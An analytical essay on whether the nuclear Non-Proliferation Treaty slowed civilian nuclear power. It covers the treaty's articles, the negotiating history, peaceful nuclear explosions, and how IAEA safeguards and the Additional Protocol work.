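# Did the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slow civilian nuclear energy?

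## What the treaty restricts and what counts as slowing nuclear energy

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, it came into force in March 1970, and in 1995 its members agreed to keep it indefinitely. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members, the non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and are promised help in doing so.

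Governments have argued for decades over whether that promise has been kept. Developing countries often complain that export controls infringe their rights, but *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) finds "little empirical evidence" for the complaint. Goodman spent thirty years working on nuclear policy at the US State Department, and he supports the remark by citing his own earlier article. He may still be right, but testing the complaint requires deciding what would count as evidence, which is harder than it sounds.

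Nuclear power is a large industry, but its share of the world's electricity is shrinking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. Its latest figures, summarised in Hunt's *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (2026), show 413 operable reactors with a capacity of 377 gigawatts at the end of 2025. They supplied 8.4% of the world's electricity that year, down from 8.7% in 2024. Output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026), but the share fell because total electricity generation grew faster. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026), a table from January, lists reactors running in 31 countries, and the agency's database then showed 63 more under construction.

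Totals differ by a few reactors between sources. Governments report their own data to the IAEA, sometimes late, as GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, notes. The agency also excludes 23 long-suspended reactors from its operating total, 19 in Japan and four in India. Its director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN in October that nuclear power's share was 10%, a figure that appears in ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026), but the published 8.4% is the better figure.

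### Where power and weapons overlap

A power reactor produces heat by splitting uranium-235 atoms with neutrons. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms, and operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate. The heat boils water into steam, which turns a turbine, as in a coal plant.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Most reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5%, so the uranium has to be enriched, which means raising that share. Weapons need a far higher share, which the same process can reach if carried further. A country with an enrichment plant for reactor fuel therefore has most of what it would need to make bomb material.

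Civilian and weapons technology overlap again after the fuel is used. In a running reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which remains in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates out the plutonium and the leftover uranium. The plutonium can go back into reactors, especially breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium fuel than they consume. It can also be used in weapons. Nuclear electricity does not depend on reprocessing. ICJT (2026), a Slovenian nuclear training centre, reports from an IAEA inventory that operators have reprocessed only about a quarter of the roughly 448,000 tonnes of used fuel produced so far.

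An ordinary power reactor without an enrichment or reprocessing plant is a much poorer route to a bomb. Its fresh fuel is far too dilute to explode. Its plutonium is in used fuel that people cannot handle without heavy shielding, and after years in a commercial reactor, that plutonium has a mix of isotopes that weapon designers do not favour. A government that wanted the plutonium would still have to build a reprocessing plant and keep inspectors from noticing.

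The treaty's early advocates also worried about power reactors. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes from the teaching site NuclearPolicy101, recounts the warnings that Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, gave the UN in 1959. He argued that power reactors made plutonium as a direct by-product, and that governments that owned them would find it increasingly hard to resist pressure at home to make nuclear weapons.

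So a rule aimed at enrichment and reprocessing could in principle leave reactor building almost unaffected, as long as reactor owners can buy fuel from someone else. Much of the later dispute is about how far a country can rely on being able to buy that fuel.

### What Articles I to VI require

Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II forbids the other members from receiving or making such weapons, or seeking help in making them.

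Article III affects the nuclear power industry by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all of its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The article also bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. The treaty text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires safeguards "to avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

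Article IV, the civilian half of the bargain, affirms an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as the use conforms with Articles I and II. It also commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Article V promised the non-nuclear-weapon states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but this provision was never used. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

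The treaty does not cap the number of reactors or ban any type of reactor, and it does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Goodman reads it as generally permitting both when they do not serve weapons, while leaving every supplier free to refuse a particular sale. Drafters rejected amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel-making technology, and governments still dispute what Article IV gives them.

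The treaty's inspection duty covers about a third of the world's operating reactors. Of the 415 in the IAEA table, 134 are in non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty. Another 254 are in the five nuclear-weapon states, which Article III does not oblige to accept safeguards, and 27 are in India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty. The IAEA inspects some of the reactors in these two groups under separate arrangements. If compulsory inspection slowed nuclear power, it did so directly only in countries that now hold a minority of the world's reactors, though their share might be small because of the rules.

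### Rules that people run together

People often use "the NPT" as shorthand for every obstacle a country faces in getting a reactor. The shorthand combines five different obstacles, which different parties created.

The treaty is a set of promises between governments. IAEA safeguards are inspections that check whether countries keep some of those promises, but the agency is older than the treaty and was inspecting nuclear material before the treaty took effect in 1970. A country could object to a particular inspection practice without objecting to anything in Articles I to VI.

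Supplier export rules are separate from the treaty itself. In 1971 exporting states set up the Zangger Committee to agree on which equipment should trigger the safeguards that Article III requires, and it published its list in 1974. After India's nuclear test that year, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Goodman notes that its guidelines exceed what the treaty requires, since they cover "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, and are stricter on enrichment and reprocessing. The guidelines are an agreement among sellers, and many of the buyers had no part in writing them.

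National laws and sanctions come from individual governments and the UN Security Council. American firms, for instance, may not export reactors or fuel to a country until Washington has concluded a "123 agreement" with it. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran after the IAEA's board found that they had broken their safeguards obligations. The Council's power to do so comes from the UN Charter, which predates the treaty by more than two decades. But the breaches concerned inspections that the treaty had made compulsory, so attributing the resulting damage to sanctions alone would be too simple. The useful test for any such measure is whether governments would plausibly have adopted it without the treaty.

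Reactor safety regulation exists to prevent accidents and releases of radiation, so it does not belong among the non-proliferation rules. Countries would need it even if nobody had ever built a bomb. The IAEA works on both safety and safeguards, which encourages people to confuse the two, but each state is entirely responsible for safety, as the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, reaffirmed at the agency's March board meeting. Licensing delays and added safety equipment can make a reactor late and expensive, and attributing those delays and expenses to the treaty would greatly overstate its effect.

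### Four meanings of "slowed"

Most people who say that the treaty slowed nuclear energy mean that the world has fewer reactors than it would otherwise have. Good evidence for this would be a planned reactor that a government or company dropped because of an identifiable rule, with no other supplier stepping in. Another kind would be countries under a restriction building fewer reactors than otherwise similar countries not under it. If the number of construction starts (counted from the first pouring of concrete) was already falling before a rule took effect, the rule did not start the decline.

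Recent figures show how easy it is to go wrong here. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency, counts ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Both are nuclear-weapon states, free of compulsory inspection, and it is tempting to conclude that the rules have strangled building everywhere else. But the United States, France and Britain enjoy the same exemption and started nothing that year. Something else must be holding those three back, and it may be holding back other countries as well. (Even the raw counts need care: in mid-January the IAEA database showed only three starts for 2025.)

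According to the same review, 94% of the reactors started over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. When an American rule blocks an American sale and the customer buys a Russian reactor instead, an American company loses business, but the number of reactors in the world is unchanged.

Nuclear energy can also be slowed by delays to plants that still get built. A count of reactors thirty years later would miss these delays, so measuring them requires the dates when the parties signed the contract, the exporting government gave its permission, the builders poured concrete, and the plant first supplied the grid. A three-year wait for an export permit delayed a plant only if everything else was ready. If the buyer spent the same three years failing to find a loan, the plant would have been late even without the wait for the permit.

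The treaty could also slow nuclear energy by making it more expensive. Inspections take staff time and equipment. Restrictions may leave a buyer with fewer competing sellers, and a country cut off from imports may have to develop at home what it could have bought for less. To show this, a researcher needs accounts that separate non-proliferation costs from safety costs, interest and ordinary overruns. The researcher also needs to know who paid, since the IAEA covers part of the inspection bill from its own budget. The size of the added cost matters as much as whether there was one, because a cost equal to a tiny fraction of the price of electricity could hardly have stopped many reactors.

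The remaining possibility is that countries gave up particular technologies, chiefly reprocessing and the breeder reactors that depend on it. These decisions may be unusually well documented, because governments tend to announce them and give reasons. But the stated reasons do not show whether a programme would otherwise have survived. One that a president cancelled over weapons fears might have ended a few years later anyway, because fresh uranium was cheaper than separated plutonium. Three quarters of used fuel has never been reprocessed, but either weapons fears or economics could explain that. A better test is how the technology fared in countries that kept it and faced no pressure to drop it. If breeders failed commercially there too, then the rules changed which technologies the industry used without much reducing the world's electricity supply, and may even have saved some money.

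### Slower than what?

The growth of nuclear energy since 1968 does not rule out that the treaty slowed it. Goodman says nuclear power has spread from six countries in that year to more than thirty. Six looks too low, because Canada, Italy, Belgium, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and four of the five nuclear-weapon states had all connected power reactors by then. He also notes that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than rising prices, population and membership would explain, and he gives the treaty part of the credit.

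A decline in nuclear energy wouldn't prove that the treaty slowed it, either. In *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, a critic's summary of an independent annual survey of the industry, Green (2026) reports that the number of operating reactors peaked at 438 in 2002 and that nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996. Both men compare nuclear energy with its own past. But the treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody has observed.

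Even whether the treaty slowed or helped nuclear energy depends on what would have happened without it. Two hypothetical alternatives to the 413 reactors of 2025 illustrate this. If countries would have traded freely without the treaty and built 500 reactors, the treaty reduced the total by 87. But if suppliers would have become afraid to sell and stopped, leaving 330 reactors, it increased the total by 83.

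Nuclear suppliers sold readily before 1968. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in 1953, the United States spread reactor technology abroad, and *International Nuclear Controls* faults the programme for ignoring the danger that small states might build a few weapons. But the trade was never completely free. Safeguards were part of the programme from early on, so there would have been inspections even without the treaty.

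Without the treaty, more states might have built weapons, and exporters might have sold less nuclear technology as a result. Aiken predicted that states would scramble for weapons of their own, "a sort of atomic sauve-qui-peut", and forecasts made during the treaty negotiations ran as high as 25 or 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years. Exporters would then have had good reason to hold back, since any customer might be the next to arm. Goodman reports that suppliers make a milder version of this argument today, that controls help trade by giving sellers confidence that buyers will not misuse what they sell. Suppliers have an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is believable. They tightened their terms after India's single test in 1974, even with the treaty in force. But exports would have stopped entirely only if every supplier had refused to sell despite competition for contracts.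 The forecasts may also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as the protection the United States already gave its allies.

Without the treaty, the most likely outcome was probably a patchwork of bilateral deals rather than either of these scenarios. Each deal would have had its own inspection terms, which suppliers would have tightened abruptly whenever a country tested a bomb.

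That guess is too loose to yield a number of reactors. A more workable comparison removes a single rule and leaves everything else as it was when the rule took effect. For the treaty, the baseline is the bilateral agreements and IAEA inspections already in place in the late 1960s. For the supplier rules of the 1970s, it is the treaty as members had been applying it, and for sanctions on a country, it is that country trading on ordinary terms. These comparisons can use real contracts, dates and prices, but they miss any benefit that worked through the whole system. If the treaty kept a dozen governments from acquiring nuclear weapons, and exporters stayed willing to sell reactors at all as a result, a study of a single blocked sale would not detect that benefit.

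## 1946 to 1970: from secrecy to a treaty that promised nuclear trade

### Secrecy and a plan for international ownership

Non-proliferation policy began as secrecy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada announced that they would share basic science with other countries but withhold information on industrial uses until there were enforceable safeguards against military use. Congress put that condition into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which in practice also shut out Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners in building the atomic bomb. The Act also gave the American government a monopoly on fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and on the plants that produced it.

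These rules were far harder on civilian nuclear energy than anything in the later treaty. An American company could not own a reactor, and a foreign government that wanted one had to work out the engineering for itself. Several did. The first two countries to put nuclear electricity on a grid, the Soviet Union in 1954 and Britain in 1956, had no lawful access to American reactor data. Secrecy probably did more to change which reactors people built than to stop them from building. Britain, France and Canada had little or no enriched uranium in the early years, so they designed their first power reactors to run on natural uranium. (That wasn't the only reason. Britain and France also wanted plutonium for weapons, and natural-uranium reactors are good at making it.)

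Few of the American officials involved expected to keep the secrets for long. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, published a plan for international control. In June the financier Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations. Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, inspected and licensed the rest, and promoted peaceful uses (Shaker 1980, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the later treaty talks, wrote what is still the standard history of them.

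According to Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, the planners of 1946 emphatically rejected as too weak the idea of leaving nuclear plants in national hands and simply sending inspectors. Governments adopted that idea a decade later because it let them keep more sovereignty and they thought imperfect control was better than none. Talks on the Baruch Plan had failed by 1948. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before controls began, while the United States wanted the controls first.

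The Baruch Plan, the first arrangement the United States proposed, would have barred governments from running their own enrichment plants. The 1968 treaty contains no such ban, so it is much more permissive.

### What Atoms for Peace shared

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. *Why the United States Should Remain Engaged on Nuclear Power* (Bowen, 2020) explains that President Eisenhower concluded secrecy was no longer a credible strategy. In his Atoms for Peace speech that December, he proposed that governments give some of their fissile material to an international agency for use in electricity, medicine and farming. According to *International Nuclear Controls*, the programme was also meant to draw Moscow into competing over peaceful exports, which would leave it less material for a stockpile large enough to destroy America's cities.

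In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies own reactors under licence. Section 123 of the act allowed foreign sales under what are still called "123 agreements". In August 1955 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Governments released a great deal of previously secret reactor data there, but kept enrichment techniques secret. The published proceedings ran to 17 volumes, including one on power reactors and one that covered the chemical processing of fuel.

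American help spread quickly. By about 1960 Washington had cooperation agreements with roughly forty governments. It trained their engineers and offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Under the usual early terms it also leased them up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20%. Power stations followed more slowly. By June 1964 Italy had started up three, all built to British or American designs.

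The IAEA was founded in 1957. Article II of its statute, reprinted in *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*, directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to prosperity while keeping its assistance from serving any military purpose. Eisenhower had imagined the agency as a bank for nuclear fuel, but suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the agency handled little fuel.

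The checks on this trade were uneven. The United States at first inspected its own exports, then from 1960 gradually passed the job to the IAEA, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union took used fuel back from Eastern Europe, and elsewhere it often relied on having its own experts at the plant, as Shaker reports. Euratom, the nuclear body set up by six Western European countries, inspected its members' plants itself, and in 1958 the United States agreed to ship it enriched uranium on that basis. In the 1950s Canada and the United States helped India with a research reactor, requiring only a promise of peaceful use.

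Even the IAEA's inspections had a large gap. According to *IAEA and International Safeguards*, the agency inspected only the plants that a government or supplier had placed under its safeguards, so a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors.

Still, a government could buy a reactor and its fuel in 1965, though it usually had to accept some form of inspection. Any effect the treaty had on trade would be a change from those conditions.

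### What the industrial countries feared

Most of the negotiating took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen countries. According to a U.S. State Department history, five members belonged to NATO, five belonged to the Warsaw Pact and eight were non-aligned, though France never took its seat. West Germany and Japan, which had two of the most ambitious civilian programmes among countries without nuclear weapons, weren't members, so they had to press their case through allies and public statements.

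The first American draft, of August 1965, called only for members to cooperate with inspections, and the first Soviet draft, a month later, did not mention inspections. After two years of argument, the two governments presented identical drafts with the inspection article left blank. Much of the delay came from Euratom.

West Germany and Japan were developing breeder reactors and suspected that inspectors would steal the designs. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission, had complained to his American counterpart in 1964 that IAEA inspectors might come from Russia. Willy Brandt, then West German foreign minister, told parliament in April 1967 that Germany would accept nothing that hindered civilian nuclear energy, and that its future as a modern industrial state depended on this. He wanted inspectors to monitor the flow of nuclear material at a few points, using automatic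 instruments as far as possible, and otherwise not to interfere.

Brandt got much of what he asked for. The treaty's preamble endorses inspection at "certain strategic points". The "avoid hampering" clause of Article III was a smaller concession than it sounds. Shaker traces its wording to the IAEA's existing safeguards rules, so the negotiators turned an agency guideline into a treaty obligation. The clause still had practical consequences, because the inspection system the IAEA worked out in 1971 gave inspectors much narrower routine access than before.

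Euratom also kept its own inspectors. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, describes the compromise in a book that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017) published in translation. Moscow would not accept West Germans inspecting West Germans, but Euratom refused to be replaced. In the spring or summer of 1967, two American and two Soviet diplomats discussed the problem while riding up a mountain railway above Montreux. They agreed that countries could make inspection agreements with the IAEA either individually or together with other states. Euratom could then negotiate as a group, and the IAEA could check Euratom's work.

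In 1975 the treaty's members declared that inspections had not hampered any country's development. That declaration is poor evidence that earlier fears were groundless, because the countries that had worried most had little experience of the new inspections. Euratom's and Japan's agreements with the IAEA did not take effect until 1977.

Inspection also raised worries about competition. Nuclear firms in the weapon states would face no compulsory inspection, while German, Japanese, Italian and Swiss firms would have to bear the disruption of inspection and bid against them for the same export orders. The Swiss government suggested inspecting civilian plants in the weapon states too, to keep "equality in the conditions of competition".

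The Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its territory. In 1966 the United States offered to let inspectors into a commercial reprocessing plant in New York State. In December 1967 the United States and then Britain made broader offers, opening all their nuclear plants to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. Shaker says the offers were meant to show other industrial countries that inspection would not damage their exports. They helped reassure those countries but were only a partial remedy, because they were voluntary and the 1967 American offer took effect only in 1980.

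Some governments also believed that military research had given the weapon states a commercial lead, and that giving up the bomb meant giving up such spin-offs. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal". Sweden, which had explored a bomb of its own, agreed that reactor development did not need weapons knowledge. They may have been right about reactors, but they were wrong about enrichment, which had come directly out of the bomb project and which the weapon states still kept to themselves.

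The cost of inspections got no clause of its own in the treaty. Governments settled who would pay for them after 1970.

### Fuel dependence and the duty to supply

Italy's main concern was fuel. It had almost no coal or oil, and most of its early reactors needed enriched uranium, which came overwhelmingly from the United States. According to Shaker, the three American enrichment plants could do about 17.1 million units of enrichment work a year, while Britain's plant could do 0.4 million and France's at most 0.3 million, barely enough for their own needs. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials translation of Timerbaev's account, the Americans said during the talks that they had stopped a shipment on which West German nuclear plants depended. If so, Italy's concern was reasonable, but the American monopoly behind it existed before the treaty.

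In August 1967 Amintore Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, proposed that the weapon states regularly transfer some fissile material to other members at a reduced price, with part of the proceeds going to a UN fund for developing countries. Diplomats praised the plan but never seriously examined it. In February 1968 Italy proposed an amendment that would have guaranteed supplies of nuclear material and equipment for peaceful use. Italy did get the words "equipment" and "materials" added to Article IV, which until then had covered only information. The UN resolution that commended the treaty also stated that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material. Neither text specified a quantity, price or supplier.

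Developing countries pushed for the treaty to make nuclear assistance a duty. Mexico proposed in September 1967 that countries able to contribute to others' nuclear development "have the duty" to do so. Canada worried that it would have to meet every request. Britain thought some countries would expect to get for free what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found the wording too sweeping. The final text obliges countries able to contribute to "co-operate in contributing", which is weaker than a promise to contribute. Nigeria had more success when it complained that a right to take part in exchanges was worth little if nobody had to exchange anything. At the last stage, the Americans and Soviets added an undertaking to "facilitate" exchanges.

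Article IV therefore protects a member's right to develop nuclear energy but only encourages others to help. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that the article would not compel "costly new programs" or override American law, and that Washington would still decide each case separately. During the drafting, governments had asked for something close to unfettered access to the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and did not get it. The drafting history therefore doesn't support Thomas Graham, a former American arms control ambassador, who has since described the bargain as offering "unfettered access" to those benefits, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2016).

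Drafters also left out a reference to "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". *International Nuclear Controls* treats this omission and the defeat of the proposed duty to supply as signs that they thought some fuel technology too close to bomb-making to share. It says that an overwhelming majority of UN members rejected the duty. But in Shaker's more detailed account of the Mexican proposal, three exporting countries objected to an open-ended commitment, and the two co-chairmen softened the text. The stated reasons concerned cost and freedom of action.

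Switzerland listed uranium enrichment and plutonium separation among the civilian activities that the treaty would not prohibit, and neither superpower disagreed. In a planning paper of May 1968, the State Department expected members to build plutonium separation plants and breeder reactors, and warned that some could then make a bomb within a year of withdrawing. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified documents, includes one official's name for this problem, "nuclear pregnancy". American planners thus expected extensive civilian nuclear development under the treaty, including the kinds they feared, so an implicit ban in the 1968 text is not a good explanation for the later slowdown in reprocessing.

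The weapon states kept their enrichment secrets too. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, Switzerland asked for access to them. It got only a resolution inviting the weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time what they might declassify. In October 1970 the United States showed some willingness to share its enrichment technology with allies, but Shaker attributes this to competition from West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which were developing a rival method, the gas centrifuge.

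According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Western European countries, notably Italy and West Germany, also insisted that the treaty last only 25 years before members decided whether to extend it. This gave them a chance to object if the treaty damaged their industries.

India and Brazil wanted more than these concessions offered. India objected that China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, would escape inspection as a nuclear power, while India, which had not built a bomb, would have to open its plants. It claimed a right of "unrestricted" nuclear development. Brazil made a similar case and said that nuclear energy would be decisive for its economic growth. Both countries also objected that the treaty barred most of its members from developing nuclear explosives for civilian use. Article IV gave them only a conditional right to nuclear energy, and neither signed, though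 Brazil joined in 1998.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Supporters of peaceful nuclear explosions hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours, free natural gas from tight rock and hollow out underground storage. The United States had promoted the idea since the early 1960s, partly as an argument against banning all nuclear tests. Brazil and India took up the idea, and Nigeria wanted its scientists to have a chance to work on the technology.

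A nuclear explosive that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and nobody at the talks could describe a technical difference between a peaceful device and a bomb. Brazil twice proposed amendments that would have let members develop peaceful explosives themselves, but both failed. The treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire any nuclear explosive device. In compensation, Article V promised them access to the benefits of peaceful explosions, at a price kept low by excluding the cost of research.

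The treaty clearly took this civilian technology away from most of its members. One can judge what they lost by looking at the two countries that kept it and had every reason to make it work.

The American programme, Project Plowshare, set off 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. Digging with nuclear explosives threw radioactive dust into the air, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders, which was a serious obstacle for any canal. In 1970 an American commission studying a new sea-level canal across Central America decided it could not rely on the method. Explosions to release natural gas stayed underground and freed some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility wanted to sell it. Local opposition grew, funding ran out, and the programme closed in 1977.

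The Soviet Union persisted for longer. Between 1965 and 1988 it carried out about 120 peaceful nuclear explosions to probe the structure of the earth's crust, stimulate oil and gas fields, create storage cavities and put out burning gas wells. Some of these worked, at least technically. The programme ended as Mikhail Gorbachev moved towards a halt in nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, does not exempt peaceful explosions. Argentina and Brazil once refused to give up the option of such explosions but later renounced it.

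Arms control thus helped end both programmes, more obviously the Soviet one, so their closure isn't clear evidence that they lacked commercial value. But the American programme had no paying customers for its gas even while the government supported it. Because explosions of this kind generated no electricity, denying them to non-nuclear-weapon states almost certainly did not reduce the world's supply of nuclear power.

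### Did the treaty make suppliers more willing to sell?

Many defenders of the treaty believe it helped the nuclear industry by giving suppliers more confidence in their customers. Before 1970 a supplier could usually ask for inspections of what it had sold, but it had no assurance about whatever else the customer was building. The treaty provided that assurance for customers that joined.

The treaty also limited damaging competition among sellers, who could previously win contracts by demanding fewer checks than their rivals. Article III sets minimum checks that every member must require on its exports. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all said during and after the negotiations that the trust created by the treaty would lead them to cooperate more.

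Bowen quotes Graham's view that Article IV was "absolutely essential" to concluding the treaty. Graham is probably right, given how hard West Germany and Italy fought over it. The promise of trade helped bring about the treaty, but that doesn't show whether the treaty then increased trade.

If the treaty increased nuclear trade, suppliers should have sold more to countries after they joined than before, and more to members than to similar countries outside. The early record gives little support for this. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty only in 1975, and Japan in 1976. By then, all three had been building reactors and buying American enriched uranium for years. Spain joined only in 1987, when it already had eight power reactors connected to the grid, most of American design. France, which supplied one of the eight, did not join until 1992. These buyers and sellers were able to trade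 under safeguards agreed for particular plants and materials.

However, West Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed by February 1970, and suppliers may have expected them to ratify eventually. West Germany and Italy were also inside Euratom's inspection system, and all three countries were close American allies, so suppliers needed little reassurance about them. The treaty might have made more difference for customers that suppliers trusted less.

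Many of those were developing countries, and few of them got reactors. Shaker counted only twelve that expected to have power reactors running by 1984, and the number with firm plans had stopped growing by 1978. These numbers look bad for a treaty that was supposed to open up trade, but they may be poor evidence of how much suppliers trusted these countries, since a country with a small grid and no loan wouldn't have bought a reactor anyway. A UN panel of experts, reporting soon after the treaty opened for signature, urged manufacturers to take more interest in medium-sized plants, because many developing countries could not use the large ones. It also asked lenders such as the World Bank to review their conditions for financing nuclear projects.

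The argument would have better support if a government had refused an export licence while a country was outside the treaty, then granted it after the country joined, with nothing else important having changed. Evidence that exporters tightened their terms for members and non-members alike would count heavily against the argument. Shaker thought exporters were doing this by the end of the 1970s, and he was angry about it. Even so, they might have tightened their terms more, and sooner, without the treaty.

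The treaty probably had little effect in its first few years on suppliers' willingness to sell to the rich countries that bought most of the reactors. These countries had been good customers before the treaty, and they kept buying while their parliaments were still deciding whether to ratify it.

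## From 1971: how inspections work and what they cost

An IAEA committee spent the year after the treaty took effect settling how inspections would work and who would pay for them. It produced a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which has been the standard ever since, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann note in *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025). Agreements based on it cover a whole country rather than single plants.

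### Keeping the accounts

The country being inspected does most of the work, which is mainly bookkeeping. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires a government to keep a running account of its uranium and plutonium. The government divides its plants into "material balance areas", where staff can measure everything that goes in and comes out. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so mines and ore mills are exempt.

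The government sends the IAEA an opening inventory, then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month. It also gives the agency design information for any new plant before nuclear material arrives there. The agency uses the design information to choose where its inspectors will take measurements.

The operator periodically measures its nuclear material, and any gap between the measured amount and its records is called "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal at plants that handle powders or liquids, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain it. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium), in time for other governments to react.

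During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, and take measurements and samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

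The agency publishes its conclusions once a year. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports no sign that any of 181 countries with comprehensive agreements had diverted declared nuclear material. The agency concluded for only 74 of them that all nuclear material, including any the government might not have declared, was in peaceful use.

### What industry won

Most of the objections that West Germany, Japan and others raised in the 1960s influenced the model text. A government worried about spies can refuse a particular inspector. It can keep sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask for a separate balance area around a secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves it.

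Inspectors must avoid "hampering or delaying the construction, commissioning or operation of facilities". They may not run equipment, give orders to staff, or hold up a fuel shipment to check it. On routine visits they may go only to the agreed measurement points. The text also caps the days they can spend on routine inspection.

The IAEA and the inspected country each pay their own costs. The IAEA pays its inspectors and covers any extra measurements they ask for. The country and its companies pay for the accounting, the reports and their own staff's time. The agency's share comes from its regular budget, which its member governments fund, so utilities do not receive a bill for inspections.

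The inspection system did not resolve the complaint about unfair competition. In 2023 the IAEA inspected only ten facilities in the five weapon states combined. Whether this imbalance affected anyone's sales depends on how burdensome inspections were.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the treaty from the start and accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research site they had been visiting regularly. They had not seen the work nearby because routine access was limited to agreed points in declared buildings. That limit had reassured industry, but it also made it easier to hide a weapons programme. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and had to consult the government first.

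In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement. A government that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and on factories that make items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The government may shield commercial secrets during these visits.

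The protocol can also reduce the number of inspections. Once the agency is satisfied that a country has no hidden activities, it cuts back routine inspections of declared plants, since diverted fuel is of little use to a government without a secret plant to process it. Seventy states had reduced inspections for at least part of 2023. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that the agency was satisfied that 75 states had no hidden activities in 2025, and was still evaluating another 63 that had the protocol in force.

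Brazil is the best-known holdout. Its constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and since 1991 it has accepted inspections by both the IAEA and an agency it runs jointly with Argentina. Brazilian governments say this is enough and they won't take on new duties while the weapon states fail to disarm. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its nuclear submarine project. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and took months to agree with the IAEA on how much inspectors could see.

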